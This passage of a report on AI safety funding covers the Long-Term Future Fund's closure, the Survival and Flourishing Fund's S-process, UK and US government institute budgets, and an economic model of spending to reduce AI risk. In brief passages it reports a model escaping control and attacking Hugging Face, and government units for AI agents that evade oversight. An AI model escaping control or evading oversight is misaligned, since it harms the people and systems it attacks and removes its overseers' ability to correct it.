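These examples show that the fund was short of money, but they don't show how much good the grants would have done. The applicants had short track records, and a grant to retrain helps only if the person later finds useful work. The managers acknowledged that small grants might encourage talented people to live from grant to grant instead of taking jobs in technology, policy or universities. They told readers to give less if they thought the examples were a poor use of money.

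### Did FTX put individual donors off?

The loss of FTX's own gifts explains little of the LTFF's shortage. FTX gave the fund roughly $750,000, or about $60,000 a month over 2022, whereas donations from everyone except Open Philanthropy were expected to fall by about $480,000 a month.

FTX's collapse also affected the fund indirectly, because groups that had lost FTX money turned to the fund's donors. Zhang and Parikh thought this explained much of the fall in gifts. They attributed another part to losses on technology shares and cryptocurrencies, which many EA donors owned. Like Open Philanthropy, these donors could have had less to give without changing their minds about AI safety.

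The strong response in late 2023 fits that explanation, because markets had begun to recover. But the managers had also made an urgent public appeal, Open Philanthropy was tripling each gift, and people often give in December. We cannot separate these causes using the fund's totals.

The EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund that pays for building the EA movement, also received more than twice its forecast, though less than the Long-Term Future Fund. By 21 December its donors had claimed only $1.3 million of an identical $3.5 million match, which implies gifts of about $650,000. Parikh had expected it to raise only $67,000 a month. A loss of trust in effective altruism should have hurt this fund most, yet many donors were evidently still willing to give to EA institutions, even while Effective Ventures, which then housed EA Funds, was dealing with FTX's bankruptcy estate.

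Participation in the movement is some evidence that FTX did lasting damage. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that engagement with the centre's programmes fell moderately through 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025. These figures count participants, many of whom may not donate. The timing fits a damaged reputation that slowly recovered, but growing public interest in AI could also explain the growth in 2025.

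By 2025 many small donors were giving to reduce AI and other catastrophic risks. Longview Philanthropy collected $1.5 million from 2,171 people that year through its public Emerging Challenges Fund, an average of about $690 each. The fund granted just over $3.5 million in the four years from its launch in August 2022, so 2025 was probably one of its better fundraising years.

The evidence fits temporary losses of wealth and more competition for donations better than a general refusal to give after FTX. It is weak evidence about donors who left altogether, because the totals don't track individual donors. New donors worried about AI could have replaced older ones who no longer trusted EA.

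### From $12 million a year to closure

The LTFF's annual giving later fell by about 90 per cent, from the $12 million that EA Funds reported for 2022 to $1.2 million in 2025, according to Manifund's bulletin. How giving changed between those years is unclear because the fund's payout reports stop in March 2024. According to EA Funds, the LTFF made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, totalling just under $35 million. If that total and the 2022 figure were calculated in the same way, about a third of the money was given in 2022.

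*The grant decision boundary*, a later, undated post by the Long-Term Future Fund, gives fictionalised examples of grants at or just below the fund's threshold for funding. They range from $6,000 for someone to study language models at weekends to $175,000 for three years of doctoral research. The fund was still asking for more money to support such work.

Lack of staff time was also a problem. EA Funds joined the Centre for Effective Altruism in July 2025 and later admitted in a recruitment announcement that some applicants had waited too long for decisions and that it had done too little fundraising. Complaints about the application process went back to at least 2023, when one applicant wrote that experience with EA Funds was a significant part of the decision to shut down AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field.

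The managers closed the fund in August 2026. Parikh wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that he and his colleagues could do more good in other jobs, and that many other grantmakers now worked in AI safety. He also found the legal side difficult because grants to individuals, companies and groups close to politics took disproportionate time and created risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Over time he had adjusted which grants he would consider to suit the organisation, although these unusual grants were often the ones that excited him most.

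The fund still had a few million dollars when it closed. It planned to contribute about $2 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform for sharing grants among donors, and to give about a quarter of its balance to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The successor started with about $1 million, a full-time head and a plan to make grants typically below $150,000. The LTFF's balance was more than twice what it had given the previous year, which suggests that by then it was limited less by money than by its managers' time and their willingness to keep making grants.

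### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was the largest independent source of money for many organisations in the field. Tallinn made much of his fortune from technology, but his giving through SFF grew after FTX failed. *Survival and Flourishing Fund*, a page on the reference site Longterm Wiki, lists yearly totals copied from the fund's homepage: $16 million in 2022, $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. These totals include causes other than AI. The increase from 2022 to 2023 was about three times the LTFF's gap of $450,000 a month, or $5.4 million a year.

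SFF allocates money through a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* and its reports on individual rounds describe a system in which several evaluators, called recommenders, compete to direct a donor's money:

1. Organisations apply. To be sure of consideration, an applicant must first win a "speculation grant", a quick award from someone with a small budget.
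2. Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant he or she wants to support. It shows how valuable the first dollar would be, how quickly that value would fall, and when more money would be useless.
3. The recommenders read one another's notes, discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
4. The donor reads the notes, watches the discussions and draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much money to entrust to each.
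5. Software allocates the budget in small steps, such as $1,000. At each step the donor's curves determine which recommender receives the money, and that recommender's curves determine which applicant gets it. The software then lowers the values to reflect what it has already allocated.
6. The donor reviews the result and can change the final amounts.

Suppose a donor has $300,000 and two recommenders, Ada and Ben, and the software works in steps of $100,000:

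| | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's value for money given to Ada | 10 | 8 |
| Donor's value for money given to Ben | 9 | 6 |
| Ada's value for project X | 10 | 6 |
| Ada's value for project Y | 7 | 3 |
| Ben's value for project Y | 9 | 5 |
| Ben's value for project Z | 8 | 4 |

Ada receives the first $100,000 and gives it to X. The donor now values giving Ada another $100,000 at 8, below the 9 for Ben, so Ben receives the second $100,000 and gives it to Y. Ada receives the last $100,000. She would have given it to Y, but Y already has its first $100,000 and she values a second at only 3, so she gives it to X. X ends up with $200,000, Y with $100,000 and Z with nothing, although Ben rated Z highly.

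No project needs a majority in this system, so one enthusiastic recommender can secure money for an idea that the others dislike. This helps unusual research, but it also means that one person's mistake can lead to a grant. In 2025 SFF used twelve recommenders in three groups. Principles of Intelligence, a research group, was awarded $1,014,000, of which all but $12,000 came from the three recommenders in the "Freedom Track", according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). SFF also created an artificial recommender by averaging everyone's curves, which favours applicants with broad support. This artificial recommender supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 for the research organisation FAR AI.

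Tallinn spent much more in that round than SFF had planned. The recommendations came to $34.33 million, compared with an estimate of $10 million to $20 million, and about 86 per cent of the money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. About $9.7 million depended on recipients finding matching gifts from others. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) describes a simulation with a budget $15 million larger. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received another $1.21 million. The recommenders therefore still saw uses for more money, though Tallinn had chosen not to fund them.

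The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) could not replace the LTFF for most individuals because its eligibility rules limit grants to registered organisations (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). Some researchers get around this by finding a charity to receive the money for them. For example, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who received $50,000 from the LTFF in 2021, was awarded $258,000 through Lightcone in 2025. But only five of the recommendations published for that round were for less than $50,000.

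The process is also slow for someone without a salary. Applications for the 2026 round closed on 22 April, and SFF expected to announce its main recommendations in September. A recommender in that round complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the system burdened applicants and evaluators, and guessed that its grants achieved somewhat more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

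### Who else filled the gap

Manifund came closest to replacing the LTFF's small grants. In 2025 it made 234 AI safety grants worth about $6 million, an average of about $26,000. That is nearly as many grants as the LTFF made in the year to March 2023. Applicants post their plans publicly, and regrantors can decide within days. Some of the money came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which the former investment manager JueYan Zhang founded in 2023 to pool donations for urgent opportunities. That fund also supports larger programmes, such as the UK government-led AISI Alignment Project.

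Longview moved far more money, over $50 million in 2025, but mainly helped larger projects and wealthy donors. People giving more than $100,000 could use its private funds and talk to its grantmakers. Contributions to its public fund equalled about 3 per cent of what it directed that year.

Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in 2026, combines large donors with small grants. Individuals, companies and charities can apply, and the platform imported most of the LTFF's open applications. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with further rounds about every three months. He tried a similar idea in 2023 with Lightspeed Grants, mainly using Tallinn's money, as Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* describes.

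The new platform uses a multi-donor version of the S-process, in which donors share the cost of projects they all like. Suppose one donor has a budget of $6 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $2 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so the larger donor pays $75,000 and the smaller $25,000. The smaller donor then pays the last $50,000 alone. Neither gains by waiting for the other to pay for everything. The platform charges a fee of up to 5 per cent, part of which pays the evaluators.

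These funders more than replaced the money the LTFF had lost, but more of their funding went to established organisations than to people starting out. They did less to make the field independent of its largest donors. Tallinn paid for all of SFF's 2025 round, and he and Moskovitz both joined the first round of Lightcone Commons.

Small donors had fewer options by late 2026. Longview Philanthropy decided to close its public fund because it could achieve more by advising major donors, according to its *Emerging Challenges Fund*. Lightcone Commons expects donors to consider giving at least $50,000 in a round. Giving What We Can, which recommends funds to the public, had relied on the LTFF and Longview's fund for its advice on catastrophic risks. It approached eight possible replacements, but only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready for evaluation in 2026, according to its *Our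 plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. People could still give to the Transformative AI Fund, but Giving What We Can did not expect to evaluate it until early 2027.

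## The UK AI Security Institute: how much governments have paid

Governments have paid for little AI safety research, though they have far more money than any of the donors described so far and their budgets do not depend on one family's fortune or reputation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is among the more generous public bodies in the field. Its American counterpart has had about an eighth of AISI's budget.

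### The institute and its budget

AISI began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, when the UK hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests powerful models for dangerous abilities and does its own research on how to control them. It employs over a hundred technical experts, according to the UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

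The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published its research budgets up to 2030 in October 2025. It gave AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, or £240 million in all (DSIT, 2025). According to a footnote, this would "maintain current operations". The annual budget would fall by 9 per cent in cash. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about 16 per cent less than £66 million did in 2025/26.

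Over the same period, DSIT's total research budget was to grow faster than prices. AISI's share of the spending listed in the plan was about 0.4 per cent. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious projects in many sciences, was to grow from £184 million to £400 million a year. DSIT also promised to look for ways to give ARIA more if good investments appeared, but made no such promise about AISI.

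A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, increasing the four-year plan by half. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, this would raise AISI's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year.

The new money was part of a larger package for AI safety and British technology firms, which Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put at more than £700 million, so AISI received about a sixth. The package also included £165 million to protect against biological threats, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £40 million for a unit to detect and respond to AI agents that escape their intended controls. That unit deals with a central worry of AI safety research, but its job is to handle incidents, not to prevent them as alignment research tries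 to do.

### How much reaches outside researchers

The department's plan gives a single figure for everything AISI does, including staff and testing, so the grants have to be added up separately. Besides the Alignment Project, AISI has run two smaller programmes. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, for protecting infrastructure and social systems from AI-related risks. The UK government also announced a £5 million Challenge Fund, with up to £200,000 per project, for research on subjects such as preventing the misuse of AI.

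Together with the Alignment Project's £27 million, this brings the total for the three programmes to at most £36 million over several years, of which OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Even if AISI paid all the rest, that would be less than half of its budget for 2025/26 alone. Most of AISI's money therefore probably pays for its own testing and research. That work is valuable to the field, and AISI offers researchers jobs, but university groups and nonprofits cannot apply for the money that funds it.

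### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project pays for research on how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions and how to design systems that would not attempt them. It started in July 2025 with £15 million, a week after the White House called for similar funding in the United States, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. At the launch, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time."

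By early 2026 more partners had joined and the fund had grown to £27 million. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists public partners including ARIA, the research funder UKRI, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. The private partners include Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences, and AI companies such as OpenAI. OpenAI contributed 21 per cent of the total, so governments supplied at most £21.4 million, and less if other private partners also gave cash. Some partners offered computing power or investment in start-ups.

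In dollars, the fund was worth about $36 million, close to the $40 million Open Philanthropy offered in its 2025 call for technical research. This made the project a major source of money for alignment research, though it was small by the standards of government science.

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff judged each one on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability. They invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and sent the proposals to expert reviewers and a final board. The project funded 60 of the proposals, in fields from mathematics and learning theory to economics. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

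About 7.5 per cent of applicants and 59 per cent of those shortlisted received money. These figures do not measure how many good proposals went unfunded, because some of the 41 unsuccessful finalists may have had weak plans and some strong proposals may have missed the shortlist. Giving all 41 finalists a grant of average size would have cost about £18 million more. That is a rough upper estimate of the funding shortage among finalists, and less than a third of AISI's budget for one year.

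A second round did not follow as planned. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Our priority research areas* that it expected applications to reopen that summer. By August the project's home page said, without explanation, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. A lack of interested researchers was probably not the reason, after more than 800 applications. Staff time may have been one limit, since each shortlisted applicant was to spend four weeks working with a research sponsor on the full proposal. Money may have been another, because the extra £120 million came only in October.

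The AI Security Institute planned to pay its grants monthly in arrears, after grantees had reported on agreed milestones, and would consider one advance payment only in exceptional circumstances. A university can pay salaries while it waits for the money, but a new nonprofit without savings may not be able to. These public grants therefore cannot easily replace the small, quick awards that the Long-Term Future Fund made to individuals.

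### The National Science Foundation's programme

The main American programme for outside researchers began earlier and was smaller. In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's university research, invited proposals on the safety of systems that learn from data. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $10 million a year for two years, with about nine awards expected each year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

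Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the money, so the federal government paid about $7.5 million a year. According to NSF, the first awards totaled $10.9 million. ExecutiveGov reported that they went to 11 projects, an average of about $1 million each.

Not all of this money went to AI safety research in the sense used here. The call covered hidden failures, such as a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", and methods for examining a model's internal logic, but also ordinary reliability in medicine, finance and self-driving machines. Applicants had to define safety for their system and provide rigorous evidence that the system met that definition. This requirement suits a robot with a narrow task better than a general-purpose language model, whose possible behaviour is much harder to specify.

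NSF already had staff and reviewers to assess proposals, so the partnership let Open Philanthropy support university research without reading each application itself. This helped because Open Philanthropy had only one person working mainly on technical grants at the time. However, it had less control over the subject, and the program was slow to start. According to the forum post *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, the two sides negotiated for a year before NSF issued the call.

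NSF has since archived the programme. AI Forge, a joint plan by NSF and the defence research agency DARPA, may succeed it. In June 2026 the grants website Granted AI expected AI Forge to offer universities about $750,000 to $3 million per project.

### The American testing centre

The closest American equivalent to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. CAISI received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. AISI's planned £60 million a year is about $80 million, or eight times what CAISI received each year, although the UK has only about a fifth of America's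 population.

The 2026 budget also did little to protect CAISI's funding. Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, but no more than $10 million on CAISI, according to the text quoted by Federal Budget IQ.

President Trump's administration has requested a large funding increase for CAISI and deep cuts to other science in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) compares the request with the previous year's budget. In the table, the 2026 figure for NSF is the 2027 request plus the proposed cut.

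| Millions of dollars | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 10 | 27 |
| NIST's main AI programme, including CAISI | 56 | 73 |
| All of NIST | 1,847 | 854 |
| NSF | about 8,800 | 4,000 |

The cut to NIST affects research less than its size suggests, because about $663 million of the $993 million comes from one-off projects that members of Congress had added in 2026, and another $175 million from closing a programme that helps small manufacturers. The proposed cut to NSF matters more for AI safety. NSF is a major funder of computer science at universities, so losing more than half of its budget would probably reduce the number of new researchers, even if CAISI could hire about 30 more people.

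Congress had not settled these figures by early December 2026. Science agencies were working under a temporary budget that was due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Temporary budgets usually continue the previous year's spending, so CAISI is still waiting for an increase that both the administration and many members of Congress support.

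A separate bill would give CAISI a permanent legal basis. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved it. The bill provides $20 million a year, though its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need close to $100 million.

### Why public money is small or slow

The budget calendar causes some of the delay. In the United States, fiscal year 2026 began in October 2025, but Congress did not agree on NIST's budget until January. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the executive branch was still reviewing the spending plan in late March, almost halfway through the fiscal year. Work on the 2028 budget was also due to begin in 2026. An official who notices a new risk after the budget request has gone in may therefore wait more than a year for money to study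 it. A private regrantor can approve a grant in days.

The UK's multi-year plans give an institute more certainty, but they can also fix its funding at a low level for years. The 2025 plan would have held AISI's funding at £60 million until 2030, however fast AI improved. DSIT did allow itself to move money between programmes, and ministers can revise a plan, as they did with the increase of October 2026.

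AI safety also competes with everything else a government pays for. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* divides $81 billion among bodies that include the Justice Department, NASA and the Census Bureau. In the UK, HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) put government debt interest at an average of £14 billion a year above the spring forecast. That increase is more than 230 times AISI's planned annual budget.

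Governments have trouble hiring even when they find the money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISI could use more resources, but that people able to test advanced models could easily earn more at companies. AISI has recruited former senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It credits a special structure that lets it work like a start-up, though its larger budget must also help. CAISI could use extra money to pay specialists more, so its difficulty in hiring is partly due to a lack of funds.

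Changes in policy have had mixed effects. When Britain renamed AISI, DSIT presented the change as part of a plan for national security and economic renewal. CAISI's aims moved further from the risks of uncontrolled AI. In March 2026 NIST listed them as helping Americans adopt AI, promoting American AI abroad, following competition with China, and keeping American systems secure. In its request for 2027, the administration justifies the extra money mainly by citing innovation and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", although the money would also pay for tests of models' weaknesses and threats to national security.

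The institute continued to work on alignment after it was renamed. The Alignment Project started five months later, and the UK government argued that solving alignment would help growth by making people trust AI enough to use it. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) listed AI systems that evade human oversight as a danger to essential services. The emphasis on security may even have helped AISI get funding from a government short of money. But a government that pays for alignment research because it promotes growth may lose interest in research that shows a product should be delayed.

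Technology investors and executives have also organised against AI regulation. Leading the Future, an American political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, supports candidates who oppose strict rules. This opposition does little to explain CAISI's small budget, because CAISI tests models and develops standards but cannot order companies to do anything, and the House committee approved Obernolte's bill unanimously. The opposition may still matter indirectly, since a government that does not plan to regulate AI needs fewer people who can check whether companies obey rules.

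### The case against larger budgets

Officials who resist larger budgets for AI safety research mostly say that money is limited or that nobody knows how much the work needs. Few argue that the research is worthless. The Senate Appropriations Committee described its bill as a balance between competing needs while the country was trying to control federal spending. Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise CAISI's yearly budget to $100 million, then withdrew it because he could not yet know exactly what the centre would require.

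That caution is reasonable because CAISI would have to become ten times as large in a field with few experienced people. If it grew too quickly, it might hire weaker staff or take researchers from nonprofits that philanthropists already support. In the second case, the public budget would rise by much more than the amount of research. Similarly, DSIT reserves the right to move money away from any of its programmes that underspend or fail to deliver.

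Supporters of a larger budget reply that the need is already clear. The day before the July hearing, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped control and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Obernolte said this showed that CAISI's work was urgent. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had been ready to support his $100 million amendment. In April, members of the House had asked for full funding of NIST's AI work in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), arguing that research on testing, security and how models work internally was essential to keeping America's lead in AI.

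The argument that money is limited is weaker for a body this small. Raising CAISI's funding from $10 million to $100 million would take about 0.1 per cent of the Senate bill's $81 billion. Supporters of hundreds of other small programmes can say the same, so the low cost does not by itself justify the increase, but it means affordability cannot be the main obstacle. The US government also pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in scientific research in a year when it planned to reduce research funding overall (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

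Uncertainty about the right amount is a better argument for increasing CAISI's budget in stages than for keeping it at $10 million. Congress could provide $30 million, see whether CAISI hires good people and produces useful tests, and then decide on the next increase. Grants to outside researchers can also grow without a large new staff if the agency already has reviewers, as NSF does. To avoid paying for work that would have happened anyway, the AI Security Institute asks Challenge Fund applicants for research that would not go ahead without its money. This only partly protects against the problem, because applicants have a reason to say they need the grant.

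### What budgets reveal about voters

AISI's planned budget comes to about 87 pence a year for each person in the UK, and CAISI's to about 3 cents for each American. These sums don't measure how much people value AI safety. Voters choose between parties with positions on hundreds of subjects, and few have heard of either institute. A budget also reflects what a service costs, which may be far below what people would be willing to pay for it, just as a £10 smoke alarm can be worth much more than that to its owner.

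Governments are especially likely to undervalue research that helps other countries. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would save each of 50 countries $10 million in expected damage. The total benefit would be $500 million, but a government that counted only its own gain would not pay for the project alone. Each would also prefer to let the others pay. The Alignment Project reduces this problem by sharing costs among several governments and private partners, and its first grants went to projects in eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

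Funding research is also only one way a government can respond to public concern. A law that makes companies test their models may cost the treasury very little, because the companies pay for the tests. A voter who wants strong protection from AI might prefer such a law to a larger research budget.

Budgets tend to reflect what politicians expect voters to notice. In 2025 British ministers could plan a small cut to AISI without much political risk. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the October 2026 increase to growing concern after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents. Narayan told an audience that month that the public was right to expect the government to take the risks seriously. The timing suggests that visible incidents can change a budget faster than years of warnings, though ministers may have been responding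 to their own experts as much as to voters.

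## How much society would pay: an economist's estimate and what polls show

Economists call AI safety research a public good because, if it lowers the risk of a catastrophe, it protects everyone, including people who didn't pay for it. Private buyers and donors usually spend too little on such goods.

Suppose a $1 billion research programme cuts everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in a million. US government agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so the extra safety is worth about $10 to each person. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $3.4 billion, more than three times the cost. But a donor who paid for the whole programme would get only $10 worth of safety.

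An AI company gains more than that, since customers may prefer a safer product. But it pays the full cost of work that protects everyone, and a rival that skips the work may release its models sooner. A small country would also gain too little to pay for the programme alone. The United States would gain enough, so the public-good problem does not fully explain why its government spends so little.

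Donors who care about strangers count other people's safety as a gain, which is why the field has philanthropic money at all.

### What it is worth to remove a 1 per cent risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimated how much Americans should be willing to pay for protection from that risk. He began with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the country's yearly output, by cutting back economic activity to avoid it. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar effort might be reasonable.

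Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that 4 per cent was not necessarily the right amount. The public-good problem also weakens the comparison. People who stayed at home during the pandemic lowered their own risk of infection, but people who pay for AI safety research lower their own risk no more than anyone else's.

His main argument therefore relies on the value of life that government agencies use to decide, for example, whether a road safety rule is worth its cost. The $10 million figure is based on what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

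By the same reasoning, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. That is more than a year of US output per person, which is about $85,000. People could pay this over 20 years at $5,000 a year, or about 6 per cent of output per person. Over ten years, it would be about 12 per cent.

Those figures assume that the money removes the whole risk. The table shows the most that would be worth paying if the money removed only part of a 1 per cent risk, for 340 million Americans over ten years. Discounting, which the table leaves out, would lower the amounts somewhat.

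| Share of the risk removed | Worth per person | Worth per year, all Americans | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $100,000 | $3.4 trillion | 12% |
| One tenth | $10,000 | $340 billion | 1.2% |
| One hundredth | $1,000 | $34 billion | 0.12% |
| One thousandth | $100 | $3.4 billion | 0.012% |
| One ten-thousandth | $10 | $340 million | 0.0012% |

The main AI safety funders expected to give about $1.85 billion worldwide in 2026. Giving that much every year for a decade would be worthwhile for Americans if it removed about 1/1,800 of a 1 per cent risk. Spending 1 per cent of GDP, or about $290 billion a year, would have to remove about one twelfth of the risk to be worthwhile.

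### Jones's model and its results

Jones also built a model to find the best amount to spend. In it, a typical person has an income y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, δ(x) is the chance that AI kills everyone at the end of the period, V is the value of the life that would follow, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. More spending reduces consumption today but raises the chance of surviving to enjoy V.

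The risk falls with spending according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk with no spending at all is δ₀, which Jones sets at 1 per cent over ten years. Money can remove only a fraction φ of it, which he sets at half. The constant α determines how quickly spending removes that half. Jones chooses it so that spending a whole year's GDP would remove 50 per cent of the removable risk, which would lower the total risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. He admits that these numbers are uncertain and varies them one at a time:

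| Assumption | Best spending each year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years, not ten | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Only the last of these cases includes people who are not yet born. Jones then ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen values, such as a risk between zero and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in another 33 per cent. These shares depend on the ranges he chose, so the 65 per cent is not the probability that the United States should spend that much.

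Spending nothing is best when the risk is low or money does little to reduce it. To test for this, Jones multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years, and the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the result is less than one, the first dollar is not worth spending. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The result would fall to 0.3 if the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, or to 0.6 if money were five times less effective.

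### Why the model's percentages are too high

The baseline result is inconsistent with Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and, in the model, lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At Jones's value of $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, a quarter of the cost.

The likely cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The formula measures the value of a life in years of consumption but counts the cost of only one of the ten years of spending. If it includes all ten, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero. Spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 a person and reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000.

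After this correction, the best amount is also zero in every other row of the table except the last, where counting one future generation raises it to about 5 per cent of GDP a year. A higher risk can also raise the amount above zero. With a risk of 5 per cent and no future generations, the corrected formula gives about 8 per cent of GDP. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

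Jones's central claim, that people who care only about themselves should usually want to spend at least 1 per cent of GDP, is therefore weaker than his results suggest. It holds only if the risk is well above 1 per cent or spending is much more effective than he assumes.

This does not mean that today's budgets are too large. The model estimates the effect of spending trillions of dollars and assumes that the first billion is only slightly more effective than later ones. In most fields, the first researchers can choose the most promising ideas. Open Philanthropy's usual rule of thumb, that each doubling of a field's money does the same amount of good, accounts for this.

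If each doubling of annual funding removed one thousandth of a 1 per cent risk, that reduction would be worth $34 billion to Americans. Going from $1.85 billion to $3.7 billion a year for a decade would cost an extra $18.5 billion, so it would be worthwhile. The next doubling would cost $37 billion, slightly more than it is worth. Under this assumption the field should have about twice its 2026 funding, which is far less than 1 per cent of GDP. If each doubling removed one hundredth of the risk instead, five doublings would be worthwhile, taking the total to about $59 billion a year.

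Other economists have also concluded that society pays too little. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compared a future with risky AI to one in which AI is certain to be safe but people give up part of their consumption every year, forever. Even with risks of about 1 per cent, they found that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption a year. They describe actual spending on safety research as close to zero as a share of world output. But they assume that the payment buys complete safety, so their figure puts a value on complete safety and doesn't estimate how much a research grant would reduce the risk.

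In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley make a more general case for spending more on preventing catastrophes. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending than governments provide, without giving full weight to all future people. They say a government that did give them full weight would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its present citizens, which a democracy cannot do.

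### Uncertain risks and research that speeds up AI

Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting past cases, and researchers who build AI may understand it well and still forecast poorly. In the simple calculation, the value of protection is proportional to the risk, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent should pay a tenth as much as someone who puts it at 1 per cent. Uncertainty alone does not justify paying nothing. If a person thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent, removing it is worth as much on average as removing a known risk of 1 per cent.

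Doubts about whether spending lowers the risk are harder to answer. No one has measured how much a dollar of safety research reduces it, and Jones's figures for that effect are assumptions. A field that receives less than $2 billion a year also could not put $290 billion to use the next year.

Jones's mitigation spending could include measures other than research, such as slower AI development, stronger defences against pandemics or better computer security, so his results are not a proposed budget for laboratories and nonprofits.

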